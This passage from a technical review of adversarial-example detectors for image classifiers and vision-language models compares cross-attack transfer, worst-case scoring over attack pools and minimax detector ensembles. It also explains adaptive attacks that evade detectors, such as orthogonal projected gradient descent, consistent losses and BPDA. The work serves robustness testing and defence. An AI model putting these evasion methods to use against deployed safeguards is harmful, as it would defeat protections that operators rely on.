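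Comparing detectors at different depths in the classifier provides further evidence. Early layers respond to fine detail in the pixels, while the last layers mostly represent the class. A disturbance should therefore be easiest to detect in the early layers, and closeness to the boundary in the late ones. Wang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the same attack, using one block of the classifier at a time. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for AutoAttack fell from nearly 100% with an early block to 94.7% with the last one, while for DeepFool it rose from 96.3% to 97.7%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, AutoAttack was again harder to detect in the last block, but DeepFool was no easier to detect there.

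Metzen and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, the last position they tried worked best for detecting DeepFool, while a middle layer worked best for FGSM and BIM.

Cohen and colleagues compared detectors that use only the last hidden layer with versions that use all layers. One was their own detector, NNIF, which finds the training images that most influenced a prediction and checks whether they are also close to the input inside the network. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

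| Detector | Layers | Trained and tested on FGSM | Trained and tested on DeepFool | Trained on FGSM, tested on DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Last | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| LID | All | 98.2% | 95.8% | 84.5% |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 96.8% | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| Mahalanobis | All | 99.8% | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| NNIF | Last | 87.8% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| NNIF | All | 100% | 99.3% | 79.8% |

Using all layers made every detector better at detecting FGSM, but it made detectors trained on FGSM worse at detecting DeepFool. The detectors probably came to rely on the disturbance that FGSM leaves in the extra layers. A designer who looked only at the FGSM results would have chosen the versions that transfer worst to DeepFool.

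### Results that do not fit

Perturbation size doesn't explain several of the results. In Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet table, some of the worst transfer is between two versions of BIM, although both are fixed-budget attacks. The detector trained on the ℓ2 version was only 61% accurate on the ℓ∞ version. The norm affects how a perturbation is spread over the image, so two perturbations can look different even if both are large.

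Metzen and colleagues also found that on ImageNet, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred well to every other attack, but on CIFAR-10 they transferred poorly. Detectors trained on BIM transferred fairly well to DeepFool on CIFAR-10. BIM's perturbations were small in that test because the researchers used the smallest budget that brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

The position of the detector may explain the rest of the difference. On CIFAR-10, the detectors trained on DeepFool were at the last position and the others were at a middle layer, so the comparison changed both the training attack and the layer. On ImageNet, all the detectors were at the same layer. Wang and colleagues' detector, which takes input from five blocks, transferred well on CIFAR-10 after training on DeepFool, with an average AUROC of 99.3%.

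The Carlini–Wagner results in Wang and colleagues' table are also surprising. Detectors trained on any other attack easily caught Carlini–Wagner images, while the detector trained on those images did badly on DeepFool and EAD, as if the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were large. A well-run Carlini–Wagner attack produces small perturbations, though Wang and colleagues say it needs relatively large ones. They tried only five values of the weight c, which may have been too few. They used the same confidence setting, κ = 0.8, for EAD, so that setting alone doesn't explain why the two attacks' results differ.

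Even their DeepFool images may not all lie near the boundary. In the one example they show, the classifier gives the wrong answer with 91% confidence, compared with 53% for the Carlini–Wagner example. They describe DeepFool as using softmax probabilities instead of scores, which can make its steps too long. When the classifier is confident, the probabilities barely change around the original image, so DeepFool greatly overestimates the distance to the boundary. With two classes and a score difference of 5, the first step would be about 15 times too long.

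The clearest exception is *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023). Its detector works with residual networks, which process an image by making a series of corrections to its internal representation. The detector measures the size and direction of each correction and passes these measurements to a random forest. Karkar and colleagues trained this transport detector and two others on FGSM with a budget of 0.03, then tested them on other attacks. The table gives the share of successful adversarial images that each detector flagged on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the last column shows NSS trained on the same attack it was tested on.

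| Test attack | Transport | Mahalanobis | NSS | NSS, trained on the test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning PGD | 96.9% | 79.8% | 93.0% | 95.9% |
| AutoAttack | 98.5% | 81.1% | 10.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepFool | 93.4% | 80.0% | 8.1% | 99.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.2% | 79.0% | 8.8% | 99.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 93.2% | 78.1% | 9.6% | 99.7% |

NSS uses only pixel statistics, with no information about the classifier's boundary, yet it detected 99.9% of DeepFool images after training on them. DeepFool must therefore have left a trace in the pixels as well as placing images close to the boundary. That trace must have differed from FGSM's, because NSS detected only 8% of DeepFool images when trained on FGSM, little more than its false-positive rate of about 5%.

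The AutoAttack result is even harder to explain by size or position. AutoAttack had the same budget as the self-tuning PGD attack and includes versions of it, yet NSS caught 93% of the PGD images and only 10% of the AutoAttack images. Karkar and colleagues generated the PGD images with the ART library and the AutoAttack images with the original code, so the detector may have learned traits of the software, such as how it handles pixel values. A tester can check for this by running the same attack in two libraries and rounding all the images in the same way.

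The transport detector did much better than NSS, but its transfer also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, it caught 99.9% of DeepFool images after training on DeepFool and 75% after training on FGSM. Karkar and colleagues also tried retraining the classifier to make its corrections as small as possible. On CIFAR-10, this raised the detector's accuracy on FGSM from 97% to 99%, but when the detector was trained on FGSM and tested on DeepFool, its accuracy fell from 91% to 76%. They suggest that the retraining made the measurements on the training attack less varied, so the detector handled other attacks less well.

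The two traces therefore explain much of the effect of perturbation size and some of the effect of layer choice. They do not explain differences between norms or the traces left by a particular algorithm or piece of software. A tester can't predict from an attack's type alone whether a detector will catch it.

### Recent detectors

Like NSS, *FeatureLens* uses only the image. It computes 51 measurements: 39 describe changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, nine describe the image's frequencies, two describe edges and texture, and one compares the image with a set of normal images. A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then classifies the image as adversarial or normal. Its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.75% when the training and test attacks were the same, and between 86.2% and 99.6% when they differed.

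These results suggest that pixel disturbances can transfer well between attacks, in contrast to the NSS results. But of the four sets of attack images in the test, only the Carlini–Wagner set came from an attack that tries to minimise the perturbation. *FeatureLens* can't measure closeness to the boundary, so its accuracy may fall if the perturbations are too small to leave much trace in the pixels. The 86% accuracy figure also doesn't separate false alarms from missed attacks.

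*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. SAEgis adds a sparse autoencoder to the model. This network represents the model's internal outputs with a few active features out of 32,768. SAEgis finds the 256 features that respond much more to adversarial images than to natural ones, and flags any image that activates too many of them.

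The cross-attack test used one attack, SSA-CWA, to select these features and two newer attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, to test the detector. All three are designed to make images that fool models other than the one used to create them, and none searches for the smallest perturbation. The comparison included a simpler detector that used the model's ordinary internal outputs, and PIP, which uses the model's attention to irrelevant questions.

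Both SAEgis and the simpler detector did much worse on the new attacks when they used the layer that passes visual information to the language model. On one dataset, the simpler detector caught almost none of the attacks. SAEgis still worked well when it used the first block of the vision encoder instead. This fits the idea that the disturbance from large perturbations is easiest to detect in early layers.

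However, the test attacks were not completely unseen. Preliminary experiments with FOA-Attack had helped choose the layers and the number of features, and the first-block version was added after the default layer did badly. The threshold also came from only 100 natural images, so the true false-positive rate could be well above the 2% target.

### How close these tests came to minimal-norm attacks

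The studies vary in how well they cover minimal-norm attacks:

| Study | Minimal-norm attacks | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | DeepFool | On ImageNet, no pixel value could change by more than 6 levels out of 255 |
| Cohen and colleagues | DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, EAD | EAD succeeded on only 48% of CIFAR-10 test images |
| Sterneck and colleagues | None | FGSM and PGD only |
| Karkar and colleagues | DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack | 100, 10, 50 and 5,000 iterations |
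| Wang and colleagues | DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, EAD | Up to 50 iterations for DeepFool; κ = 0.8 for the other two |
| *FeatureLens* | Carlini–Wagner | The other images came from FGSM, PGD and DAmageNet |
| *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* | None | Three attacks designed to transfer between models |

Some of these attacks probably produced perturbations much larger than the smallest possible. Ten iterations is very few for Carlini–Wagner, and EAD's success rate of 48% suggests a failed search. None of the studies used DDN, FMN or ALMA, so their results mainly show how detectors respond to DeepFool and similar attacks.

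### Choosing the attacks to hold out

A useful table needs rows for detectors trained on fixed-budget attacks and on minimal-norm attacks. A reasonable minimum is one row each for PGD with a small budget, PGD with a standard budget, and a strong minimal-norm attack, such as DDN for ℓ2. If the detector is meant to be trained on a mixture of attacks, the mixture should have its own row.

A tester who holds out a whole family of attacks should treat DeepFool, DDN, FMN, ALMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack as one family, because they all search for images at the decision boundary. If a detector was trained only on minimal-norm attacks, the held-out family is FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack.

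The columns should also include:

- HopSkipJump, which finds the boundary without gradients and may leave a different pattern in the pixels;
- an attack under a second norm, because transfer between norms can be poor;
- a second implementation of one attack, to check for traces left by software;
- one attack computed on a different source model. On CIFAR-100, Sterneck and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of at least 99.9% on PGD images made on the classifier it protected, but at most 36% on those made on another network.

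For fixed-budget attacks under ℓ∞, four budgets are enough to show a trend: 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The tester should also run the Carlini–Wagner attack at four confidence levels (κ). The same κ can be large for one classifier and small for another, so it makes sense to choose the levels relative to the classifier's median margin on natural images, for example 0, half the median, the median and twice the median. Each level needs a full search for the smallest perturbation that reaches it.

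Testing only the lowest and highest confidence levels can miss a gap between them. Suppose a detector for the linear example flags any image with a disturbance above 1.5 or a margin below 2. It catches the attack with κ = 0, which has a margin of 0, and the attack with κ = 5, which has a disturbance of 2. But it misses the attack with κ = 2.25, which has a disturbance of 1.45 and a margin of 2.25. The four levels above do not include this case either, since the nearest is 2.5, where the disturbance is exactly 1.5. If detection drops from one level to the next, or a result is close to the threshold, the tester should add levels around that point.

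## Scoring the worst case over several attacks

As the cross-attack tables showed, an average over several attacks flatters a detector if the attacker can choose among them.

*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) tested NSS on CIFAR-10 with 13 ℓ∞ attacks, all with a budget of 0.125 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The AUROC was above 99% on each of the twelve attacks that were versions of FGSM, BIM or PGD, and 9.4% on the other, a random search called Square Attack. The average is about 93%, but an attacker who has Square Attack has no reason to use the other twelve.

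The lowest of the 13 results is the right score if the attacker must use the same attack on every image. An attacker who can try several attacks on each image may do better, because the detector may miss different attacks on different images.

### The MEAD rule

Granese and colleagues built MEAD around the strict rule mentioned earlier, which requires the detector to flag every successful attack on an image. Their counting rules are:

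- True positive: the detector flags all the successful adversarial versions of an image.
- False negative: it misses at least one of them.
- True negative: it does not flag the natural image.
- False positive: it flags the natural image.

Failed attacks do not count, so an image is left out of the true-positive rate if every attack on it fails. (Read literally, the paper's formula gives a true positive only if every attack succeeds, but the text makes clear that this is not intended.) Each natural image still counts once, so the false-positive rate is the same as in an ordinary test.

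Suppose two attacks succeed on all of 100 images, and the detector flags 90 images from each. The joint detection rate is 90% if the detector misses the same ten images both times, 80% if the two sets of misses don't overlap, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if the misses are independent. With ten such attacks, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, and independent misses would give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The tester can't tell from the separate detection rates which case applies, so they have to record the result for each image and attack.

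A joint AUROC compares the lowest detector score among each image's successful adversarial versions with the scores of the natural images. This works because a detector flags every version of an image exactly when the lowest score is above the threshold.

### Three more loss functions

MEAD runs FGSM, BIM and PGD with four loss functions. One is the usual cross-entropy. For the other three, let p be the classifier's probabilities for the original image and p′ those for the altered image, with sums over all classes:

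- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ p log(p / p′)
- Fisher–Rao distance: 2 arccos(Σ √(p p′))
- Gini impurity: 1 − √(Σ p′²)

KL divergence and Fisher–Rao distance measure how far the prediction has moved from the original one. Gini impurity ignores the original prediction and is highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 90%. The losses change as follows when the attack lowers that probability:

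| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher–Rao | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.76 | 1.85 | 0.09 |

The first three losses keep rising after the image crosses the decision boundary, but Gini impurity peaks at the boundary. A Gini attack can therefore make a large perturbation and still leave the image with a small margin. Detectors that rely on attacked images being deep inside the wrong class are likely to miss this attack.

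In the two-cluster demonstration described earlier, detectors trained on only the Gini points or only the cross-entropy points did badly on the other kind. Granese and colleagues also trained a detector on both kinds. It was 79.8% accurate on the Gini points and 66.3% on the cross-entropy points. On each kind, it did better than the detector trained only on the other kind but worse than the detector trained only on that kind.

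PGD fools the classifier less often with the new losses than with cross-entropy. With the largest ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 95% of images with cross-entropy, 70% with Gini impurity, 62% with KL divergence and 54% with Fisher–Rao distance. The new losses are still useful in a test because a detector may miss the images on which they succeed.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Granese and colleagues trained the supervised detectors on ℓ∞ PGD images with a budget of 0.03125, about eight brightness levels. They then scored attacks together if they had the same norm and budget:

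| Norm | Attacks in each group | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | PGD with four losses | 7 budgets |
| ℓ2 | PGD with four losses | 7 budgets |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool or HopSkipJump, each alone | 3 |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM, BIM and PGD, each with four losses; one group adds Square Attack and another adds Carlini–Wagner | 6 budgets |
| None | A search over small rotations and shifts | 1 |

These are the joint results, averaged over the norms:

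| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate when catching 95% of attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 71.8% | 66.1% |
| Feature squeezing | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| MagNet | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| LID | 64.0% | 81.8% |
| KD-BU | 53.0% | 95.2% |

None of the detectors would be usable at that detection rate, since even NSS would flag two-thirds of natural images. As a group, the supervised detectors did no better than the clean-data ones. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, MagNet came first with 93.4% and NSS second with 90.7%.

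The worst-case rule applies only within a group. Each figure in the table averages the group scores in four sets, one for each norm and one for the rotation attack, and then averages the four results. The rotation attack alone therefore counts for a quarter of the total, and NSS scored 88.5% on it. NSS scored 9.4% on the group with Square Attack, which hardly shows in its overall 71.8%. A tester should also report the lowest group score.

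The ℓ1 results show that joint scores can fall for different reasons. These are AUROCs, averaged over the seven budgets:

| Detector | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher–Rao | Gini | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 73.5% | 75.4% |
| NSS | 67.4% | 67.1% | 67.6% | 67.8% | 62.9% |
| KD-BU | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.8% | 74.3% | 50.9% |

Feature squeezing fell from 92.8% on the usual cross-entropy attack to 75.4% on all four attacks together, but the Gini attack alone caused the whole drop. KD-BU scored about 70% or more on each loss separately but only 50.9% on all four together, so the attack that produced the least suspicious version must have varied from image to image. NSS lost about five points, which suggests that it gave similar scores to all four versions of an image.

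### Problems with joint scores

For feature squeezing, the joint score is higher than the score on the Gini attack alone, although the attacker has more options. Granese and colleagues explain that this can happen because MEAD discards failed attacks. Suppose a cross-entropy attack succeeds on 95 of 100 images and the detector flags all 95. A Gini attack succeeds on 70 of those 95 images, and the detector misses 20. The detection rate is 50/70, or 71%, on the Gini attack alone and 75/95, or 79%, on both attacks together. The joint rate is higher because it includes the 25 images on which only the cross-entropy attack succeeded, all of which the detector flagged.

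The undetected-success rate does not have this problem. Its joint version is the share of all test images for which at least one attack fools the classifier without the detector flagging it. This share is 20% in both cases here, and adding an attack can never lower it.

Taking the worst case also makes groups with more attacks look harder. A detector that scores images at random has an AUROC of 50% on one attack. With k attacks, the lowest of k random scores must exceed a natural image's score, which happens with probability 1/(k + 1), or 20% for four attacks and about 8% for twelve. KD-BU's joint AUROC of 36.8% under ℓ∞ therefore does not show that it was worse than guessing, and the ℓ∞ groups can't be compared directly with the much smaller ℓ1 groups.

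In practice, the misses overlap, so adding attacks can have little effect. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) tested NSS on PGD with a budget of 0.03125. Its joint AUROC was 91.0% with the cross-entropy and KL losses, 90.1% with Fisher–Rao added, and 87.3% with Gini added as well.

MEAD also assumes that the attacker can try every version of an image without consequences. This makes the attacker stronger than one facing an operator who blocks a client after the first alarm. But MEAD's attacks don't take the detector into account, as in most tests on unseen attacks.

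The joint score is therefore the worst case only for the attacks in the pool. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction by calling the worst case that its search procedure finds the "evaluation worst case". Larger pools get closer to the true worst case but take more compute. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing for classifiers, ranks worst-case testing over many attacks as the most important gap in the research, and notes that the compute per model grows with the number of attacks times the number of budgets.

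### Combining several detectors

Combining detectors might raise the joint score if they miss different attacks. The 2023 and 2024 papers, which share some authors with MEAD, combine four small networks that take only the classifier's scores as input. Each network was trained on PGD images made with one of the four losses and outputs a probability that the image is adversarial.

The combination uses a minimax rule, which makes the worst outcome as good as possible. For each input, it chooses the probability q that minimises

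the largest value, over all detectors k, of KL(qₖ ‖ q)

where qₖ is the probability from detector k, and the KL divergence measures how badly q represents that detector's answer. The solution is a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities, with new weights for every input. The 2023 version took about 95 seconds to compute the weights for one attack's images, and a faster algorithm in the 2024 version cut this to five seconds.

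With only two answers, natural or adversarial, the result depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities. If three detectors give 5% and one gives 95%, the combined probability is 50%, whereas a plain average would be 27.5%. One confident specialist can therefore count as much as three detectors that don't recognise the attack. But the rule also gives 50% if three detectors give 95% and one gives 5%, so it ignores useful agreement, and one mistaken detector can cause a false alarm.

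These are the 2023 results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack group | NSS, AUROC | Combination, AUROC | Combination, false-positive rate when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ1, budget 40 | 76.1% | 92.1% | 26.4% |
| 12 ℓ∞ attacks, budget 0.03125 | 83.0% | 82.3% | 59.7% |
| 12 ℓ∞ attacks and Square Attack, budget 0.125 | 9.4% | 88.9% | 40.8% |
| DeepFool | 57.0% | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 66.1% | 86.1% | 49.1% |
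| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 56.4% | 53.4% | 92.2% |

The largest gain, 79.5 percentage points, is on the group with Square Attack. It is weak evidence of how well the combination handles many attacks at once, because NSS also scored 9.4% on Square Attack alone, where the combination scored 91.2%. The gains on DeepFool and HopSkipJump are more relevant to minimal-norm attacks, but catching 95% of the adversarial images from these two attacks would still mean flagging about half of all natural images.

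On the Carlini–Wagner attack, the combination did little better than guessing. Adding NSS to the pool barely helped, but adding feature squeezing raised the AUROC to 86.4%. The minimax rule can't help if no detector in the pool recognises the attack. The claim that the rule is optimal depends on at least one detector being effective against each attack.

Granese and colleagues give an upper limit on the error rate for new attacks. It is the sum of the error on known attacks, a measure of how different the new adversarial images are from the known ones, and a term for any disagreement about the correct labels. The difference measure runs from 0 to 2, so if the new images are easy to tell apart from the known ones, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. This could well happen when the known attacks are PGD with a large perturbation budget and the new one is a minimal-norm attack.

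The combination's performance also depended on the training budget. With all four detectors trained on PGD at a budget of 0.03125, it had an AUROC of 91.1% on DeepFool. The AUROC fell to 81.9% with a training budget of 0.125, the value used in the table above, and to 56.3% with 0.5. But on the group of ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.5, the smallest training budget gave only 58.3%, compared with 94.6% for 0.125. A pool of detectors trained at several budgets might therefore do better than one that varies only the loss.

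Granese and colleagues suggest that attacking several detectors at once would take too much computation to be practical, but they leave this to future work. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), however, an attack designed to evade a different combined detector reduced the whole system's accuracy to 33.7% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Removing either of the detector's two scores roughly halved that accuracy, but even with both scores, the attack succeeded on most images.

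### Adding minimal-norm attacks

MEAD's groups don't suit minimal-norm attacks, because the perturbations differ in size from image to image. DeepFool, HopSkipJump and the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack were each alone in a group, so the joint rule didn't affect their scores. The searches may also have been weak, since DeepFool succeeded on only 48% of images even with no limit on perturbation size.

A tester can avoid fixed groups by recording the size of every successful perturbation:

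1. Set the detector's threshold using natural validation images.
2. Run several minimal-norm and fixed-budget attacks under the same norm, on images that the classifier gets right. Save every successful image after rounding, along with the size of its perturbation and whether the detector flags it.
3. For each original image, find the smallest successful perturbation and the smallest one that the detector misses.
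4. For each size ε, plot the share of images with a successful perturbation no larger than ε, and the share with a missed one no larger than ε.

The first curve shows how often the attacks fool the classifier. The second is the joint undetected-success rate, and the gap between them shows how much the detector helps. Suppose three ℓ2 attacks on four images give these results:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
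|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 0.2, flagged | 0.3, missed | 0.4, flagged | 0.8, flagged |
| ALMA | 0.3, flagged | 0.4, flagged | 0.6, flagged | 0.7, missed |
| PGD, budget 0.5 | 0.5, missed | 0.5, flagged | 0.5, flagged | fails |
| Smallest success | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Smallest missed | 0.5 | 0.3 | none | 0.7 |

Up to a size of 0.5, the attacks fool the classifier on three of the four images and get past the detector on two, so the undetected-success rate is 50%. With no size limit, they get past the detector on three, or 75%. The detection rates for the separate attacks are 75%, 75% and 67%, which are much higher than the joint rate of 25%.

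Testing the detector only on the smallest perturbation for each image would also be misleading, because it would leave out the PGD version of image 1 and give an undetected-success rate of 50% instead of 75%.

It also helps to report, for each attack, the number of images that only that attack gets past the detector. If the last few attacks still add many images, the pool of attacks is too small, and the true undetected-success rate is probably higher than the measured one.

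## Attacks that take the detector into account

The attacks in the tests so far ignored the detector. An adaptive attack searches for an image that fools the classifier without triggering the detector. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker should design the attack after the defence is complete. If the designer then changes the defence, the attacker has to rethink the attack.

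### Why testers need both kinds of test

A detector can do well on many unseen attacks because they all happen to leave a trace that an attacker could easily avoid. Carlini and Wagner showed this with a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which breaks an image down into principal components (patterns ranked by how much natural images vary along them) and flags images that make unusual use of the minor ones. On MNIST, it caught even a strong minimal-norm attack. The minor components of MNIST images consist mostly of border pixels, which are nearly always black because the digits sit in the middle, and ordinary attacks brighten the border slightly. When Carlini and Wagner changed only the main components, the detector missed the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the detector could not distinguish adversarial images from natural ones.

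Detector-unaware tests are still worth reporting because many attackers have limited knowledge or access. For example, an operator may use a public classifier but keep the detector on a private server, where each probe risks an alarm. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) studied nine defences against adaptive attackers who lack the weights, to see whether defences that fail against a fully informed attacker could still help against a weaker one. In *A Few Large Shifts*, an attack using 1,000 classifier queries per image reduced an unprotected classifier's accuracy to 5.5%. With the detector added at a 5% false-positive rate, the attack failed on 97.6% of images.

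Results from detector-unaware attacks are also easier to compare, because anyone can run the same attack on every detector. The result of an adaptive attack depends partly on the skill of the person who designed it.

Keeping a detector secret gives it limited protection. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained a classifier with a built-in detector on each half. Images they made to get past one also got past the other 98% of the time. The detector did not change this success rate and made the perturbations only 4% larger. Against KD-BU's density score, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge.

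Running both kinds of test also helps catch errors in the adaptive attack, which should get at least as many images through as the detector-unaware one.

### The smallest undetected perturbation

Let g(x) be the detector's score and τ its threshold, so that the detector flags x when g(x) is above τ. The minimal-norm problem then has one more condition:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) < 0, g(x + δ) ≤ τ and every pixel staying in its valid range

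Evading the detector as well as the classifier can require a larger perturbation. For example, the linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has a weight vector of length 5. At x = (2, 1), f is 5, so the decision boundary is 5/5 = 1.0 away. If the detector flags every input where |f| is below 3, the attacker has to lower f to −3, a change of 8. The smallest undetected perturbation that changes the class is therefore 8/5 = 1.6, and it moves the input to (1.04, −0.28).

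The detector forces the attacker to move the input 60% farther, but it also flags every natural input within 0.6 of the boundary. If f is spread evenly between −10 and 10 over natural inputs, the detector flags 30% of them. To cut the false-positive rate to 5%, the operator has to narrow the flagged band to |f| below 0.5, which reduces the smallest undetected perturbation to 5.5/5 = 1.1.

An ordinary minimal-norm attack would not reveal this difference, because it stops at f = 0, where the detector catches it every time with either band. A fixed-budget attack of size 2 ends at f = −5 and gets past the detector with either band, even if the attacker does not know the detector exists.

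The increase in the smallest perturbation an attack needs, here from 1.0 to 1.6 or 1.1, is a useful measure of what a detector adds. Unlike a detection rate, it does not depend on where a particular attack stops. The tester records the same two sizes for each image as in the worst-case test, but searches directly for the smallest undetected perturbation. The tester should leave out images that are misclassified or flagged before any attack. The report should give the median of each size and the false-positive rate.

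Both sizes are only upper bounds. The detector looks better than it is if the search for undetected images is poor, and worse if the search on the classifier alone is poor. The search for undetected images is harder, so it needs more steps. The tester should also consider every undetected image that other attacks have found. The sizes matter as well as the increase, since an invisible perturbation may still be invisible after it doubles.

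### Joining the two goals

Switching from a minimal-norm attack to a fixed-budget one normally makes the search easier. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* points out that this is not enough with a detector, because the attack must fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, and only one of these two hard conditions can become the objective.

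The usual methods can be compared using the same classifier with a different detector, which flags any input whose second value is below 0.5. The attacker has a budget of 1.2. The detector flags the nearest boundary point, (1.4, 0.2), but not (1.0, 0.5), which is also on the boundary and is 1.12 from the original input. An attack within the budget is therefore possible.

The traditional method adds the goals together and minimises f(x) + λ · g(x), where g(x) is 0.5 − x₂ and λ is a weight. These are the results of a perfect search within the budget:

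| Weight λ | Second value | f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.33 | −0.66 | Fools the classifier, but the detector flags it |
| 2.8 | 0.55 | −0.13 | Fools the classifier and goes undetected |
| 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | Goes undetected, but the classifier is still right |

Only weights between about 2.63 and 2.93 work. With any other weight, the attack uses too much of the allowed perturbation on one goal and misses the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* calls this perturbation waste. In a neural network, the same weight also has to work at both the start and the end of the search, and there may be no such weight.

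An attack can avoid having to choose a weight by alternating between two kinds of step. It lowers f while the classifier is still right, and lowers the detector's score once the classifier is wrong. In the example, the attack goes to (1.4, 0.2) and then zigzags along the boundary to (1.0, 0.5). Each step towards one goal partly undoes the last step towards the other, so the attack takes steps totalling 1.5 in length to travel 0.5 along the boundary.

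Orthogonal gradients reduce this waste. Before each step, the attack removes the part of the gradient that would affect the other goal. At (1.4, 0.2), the detector's gradient calls for raising the second value, which would make the classifier right again. Once the attack has removed the conflicting part, the step points straight along the boundary, and the attack reaches (1.0, 0.5) after travelling only 0.5. (In the usual notation, the paper's formula would merely rescale the gradient, but its text makes the intention clear.)

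The orthogonal attack's success also depends on where it starts. If it starts from the natural input, it can change only the first value and needs a perturbation of 1.67 to reach the boundary, which exceeds the budget. Starting from an ordinary adversarial example is therefore better here.

Orthogonal gradients fail completely against the detector that flags |f| below 3, because both gradients lie along the same line and nothing remains after the attack removes the conflicting part. Alternating steps work, and so does a weighted sum if λ is below 1. A tester should therefore try more than one method.

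### Why a poor loss makes a detector look strong

A high detection rate against an adaptive attack may mean that no undetected adversarial image exists within the perturbation budget, or that the attack's loss function led the search away from such images.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends a consistent loss, one where a better value always means a stronger attack. The weighted sum with λ = 2 is not consistent, because even a perfect search ends at an input that the detector flags. A consistent alternative is to minimise the larger of f(x) and g(x) − τ, which is below zero only if the input fools the classifier and evades the detector.

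A consistent loss can still be hard to minimise. For the detector that flags |f| below 3, this loss is the larger of f and 3 − |f|. It starts at 5, falls to 1.5 as the input approaches the boundary, then rises to 3 at the boundary. A gradient search stops at f = 1.5, where the classifier is still correct, even though an undetected adversarial input exists beyond the boundary. The tester can avoid this problem by running the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 3, which aims for f = −3.

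Carlini and Wagner encountered a poor loss function when they attacked KD-BU's uncertainty score, which measures how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. For other detectors, they had combined the classifier and detector into one classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. That class's score was the classifier's highest score multiplied by one plus the detector's output. If the classifier's highest score is 4, a detector output of 0.5 gives the extra class a score of 6, so it wins, while an output of −0.5 gives it a score of 2, so it loses. An ordinary attack on the combined network then has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

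When Carlini and Wagner used this method on the uncertainty score, the detector still caught 60% of the images. The score depends on softmax probabilities, so no single weight suited the whole search, as with cross-entropy. They then dropped the score from the loss, sampled several versions of the network with different parts switched off, and looked for an image that all of them would put in the same wrong class. This attack succeeded on 98% of images, so testing with only the first attack would have made the detector look fairly strong.

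Some detectors also have components with useless gradients. Rounding a pixel, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Tramèr and colleagues describe a common solution called BPDA, which computes the output with the real component but the gradient with a smooth substitute. For rounding, the substitute can leave the pixel unchanged. If the detector is randomized, the attack can average the gradient over many runs.

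Leaving the detector out of the loss sometimes makes an attack easier. Tramèr and colleagues found that matching internal outputs works well against many detectors. The attacker picks a natural image from another class and alters the original until its outputs at some inner layer resemble those of the chosen image. The classifier will then probably assign the altered image to the other class, and a detector that relies on those outputs has little basis for telling it from a natural image.

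### How earlier detectors fared

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner measured how much larger a perturbation had to be to get past each detector. The table gives their results for six of the ten detectors, with average ℓ2 sizes for attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class:

| Detector | Dataset | Attacker unaware of the detector | Perturbation size, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | Catches 98.5% | 2.05, 2.26 |
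| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | Catches 98% | 2.05, 2.31 |
| Network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | Catches 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169, 0.227 |
| Density score of KD-BU | MNIST | Effective | 2.05, 3.81 |
| Uncertainty score of KD-BU | MNIST | Catches 75% | 2.05, 3.68 |
| Blurring the image | MNIST | Undoes 80% of attacks | No increase |

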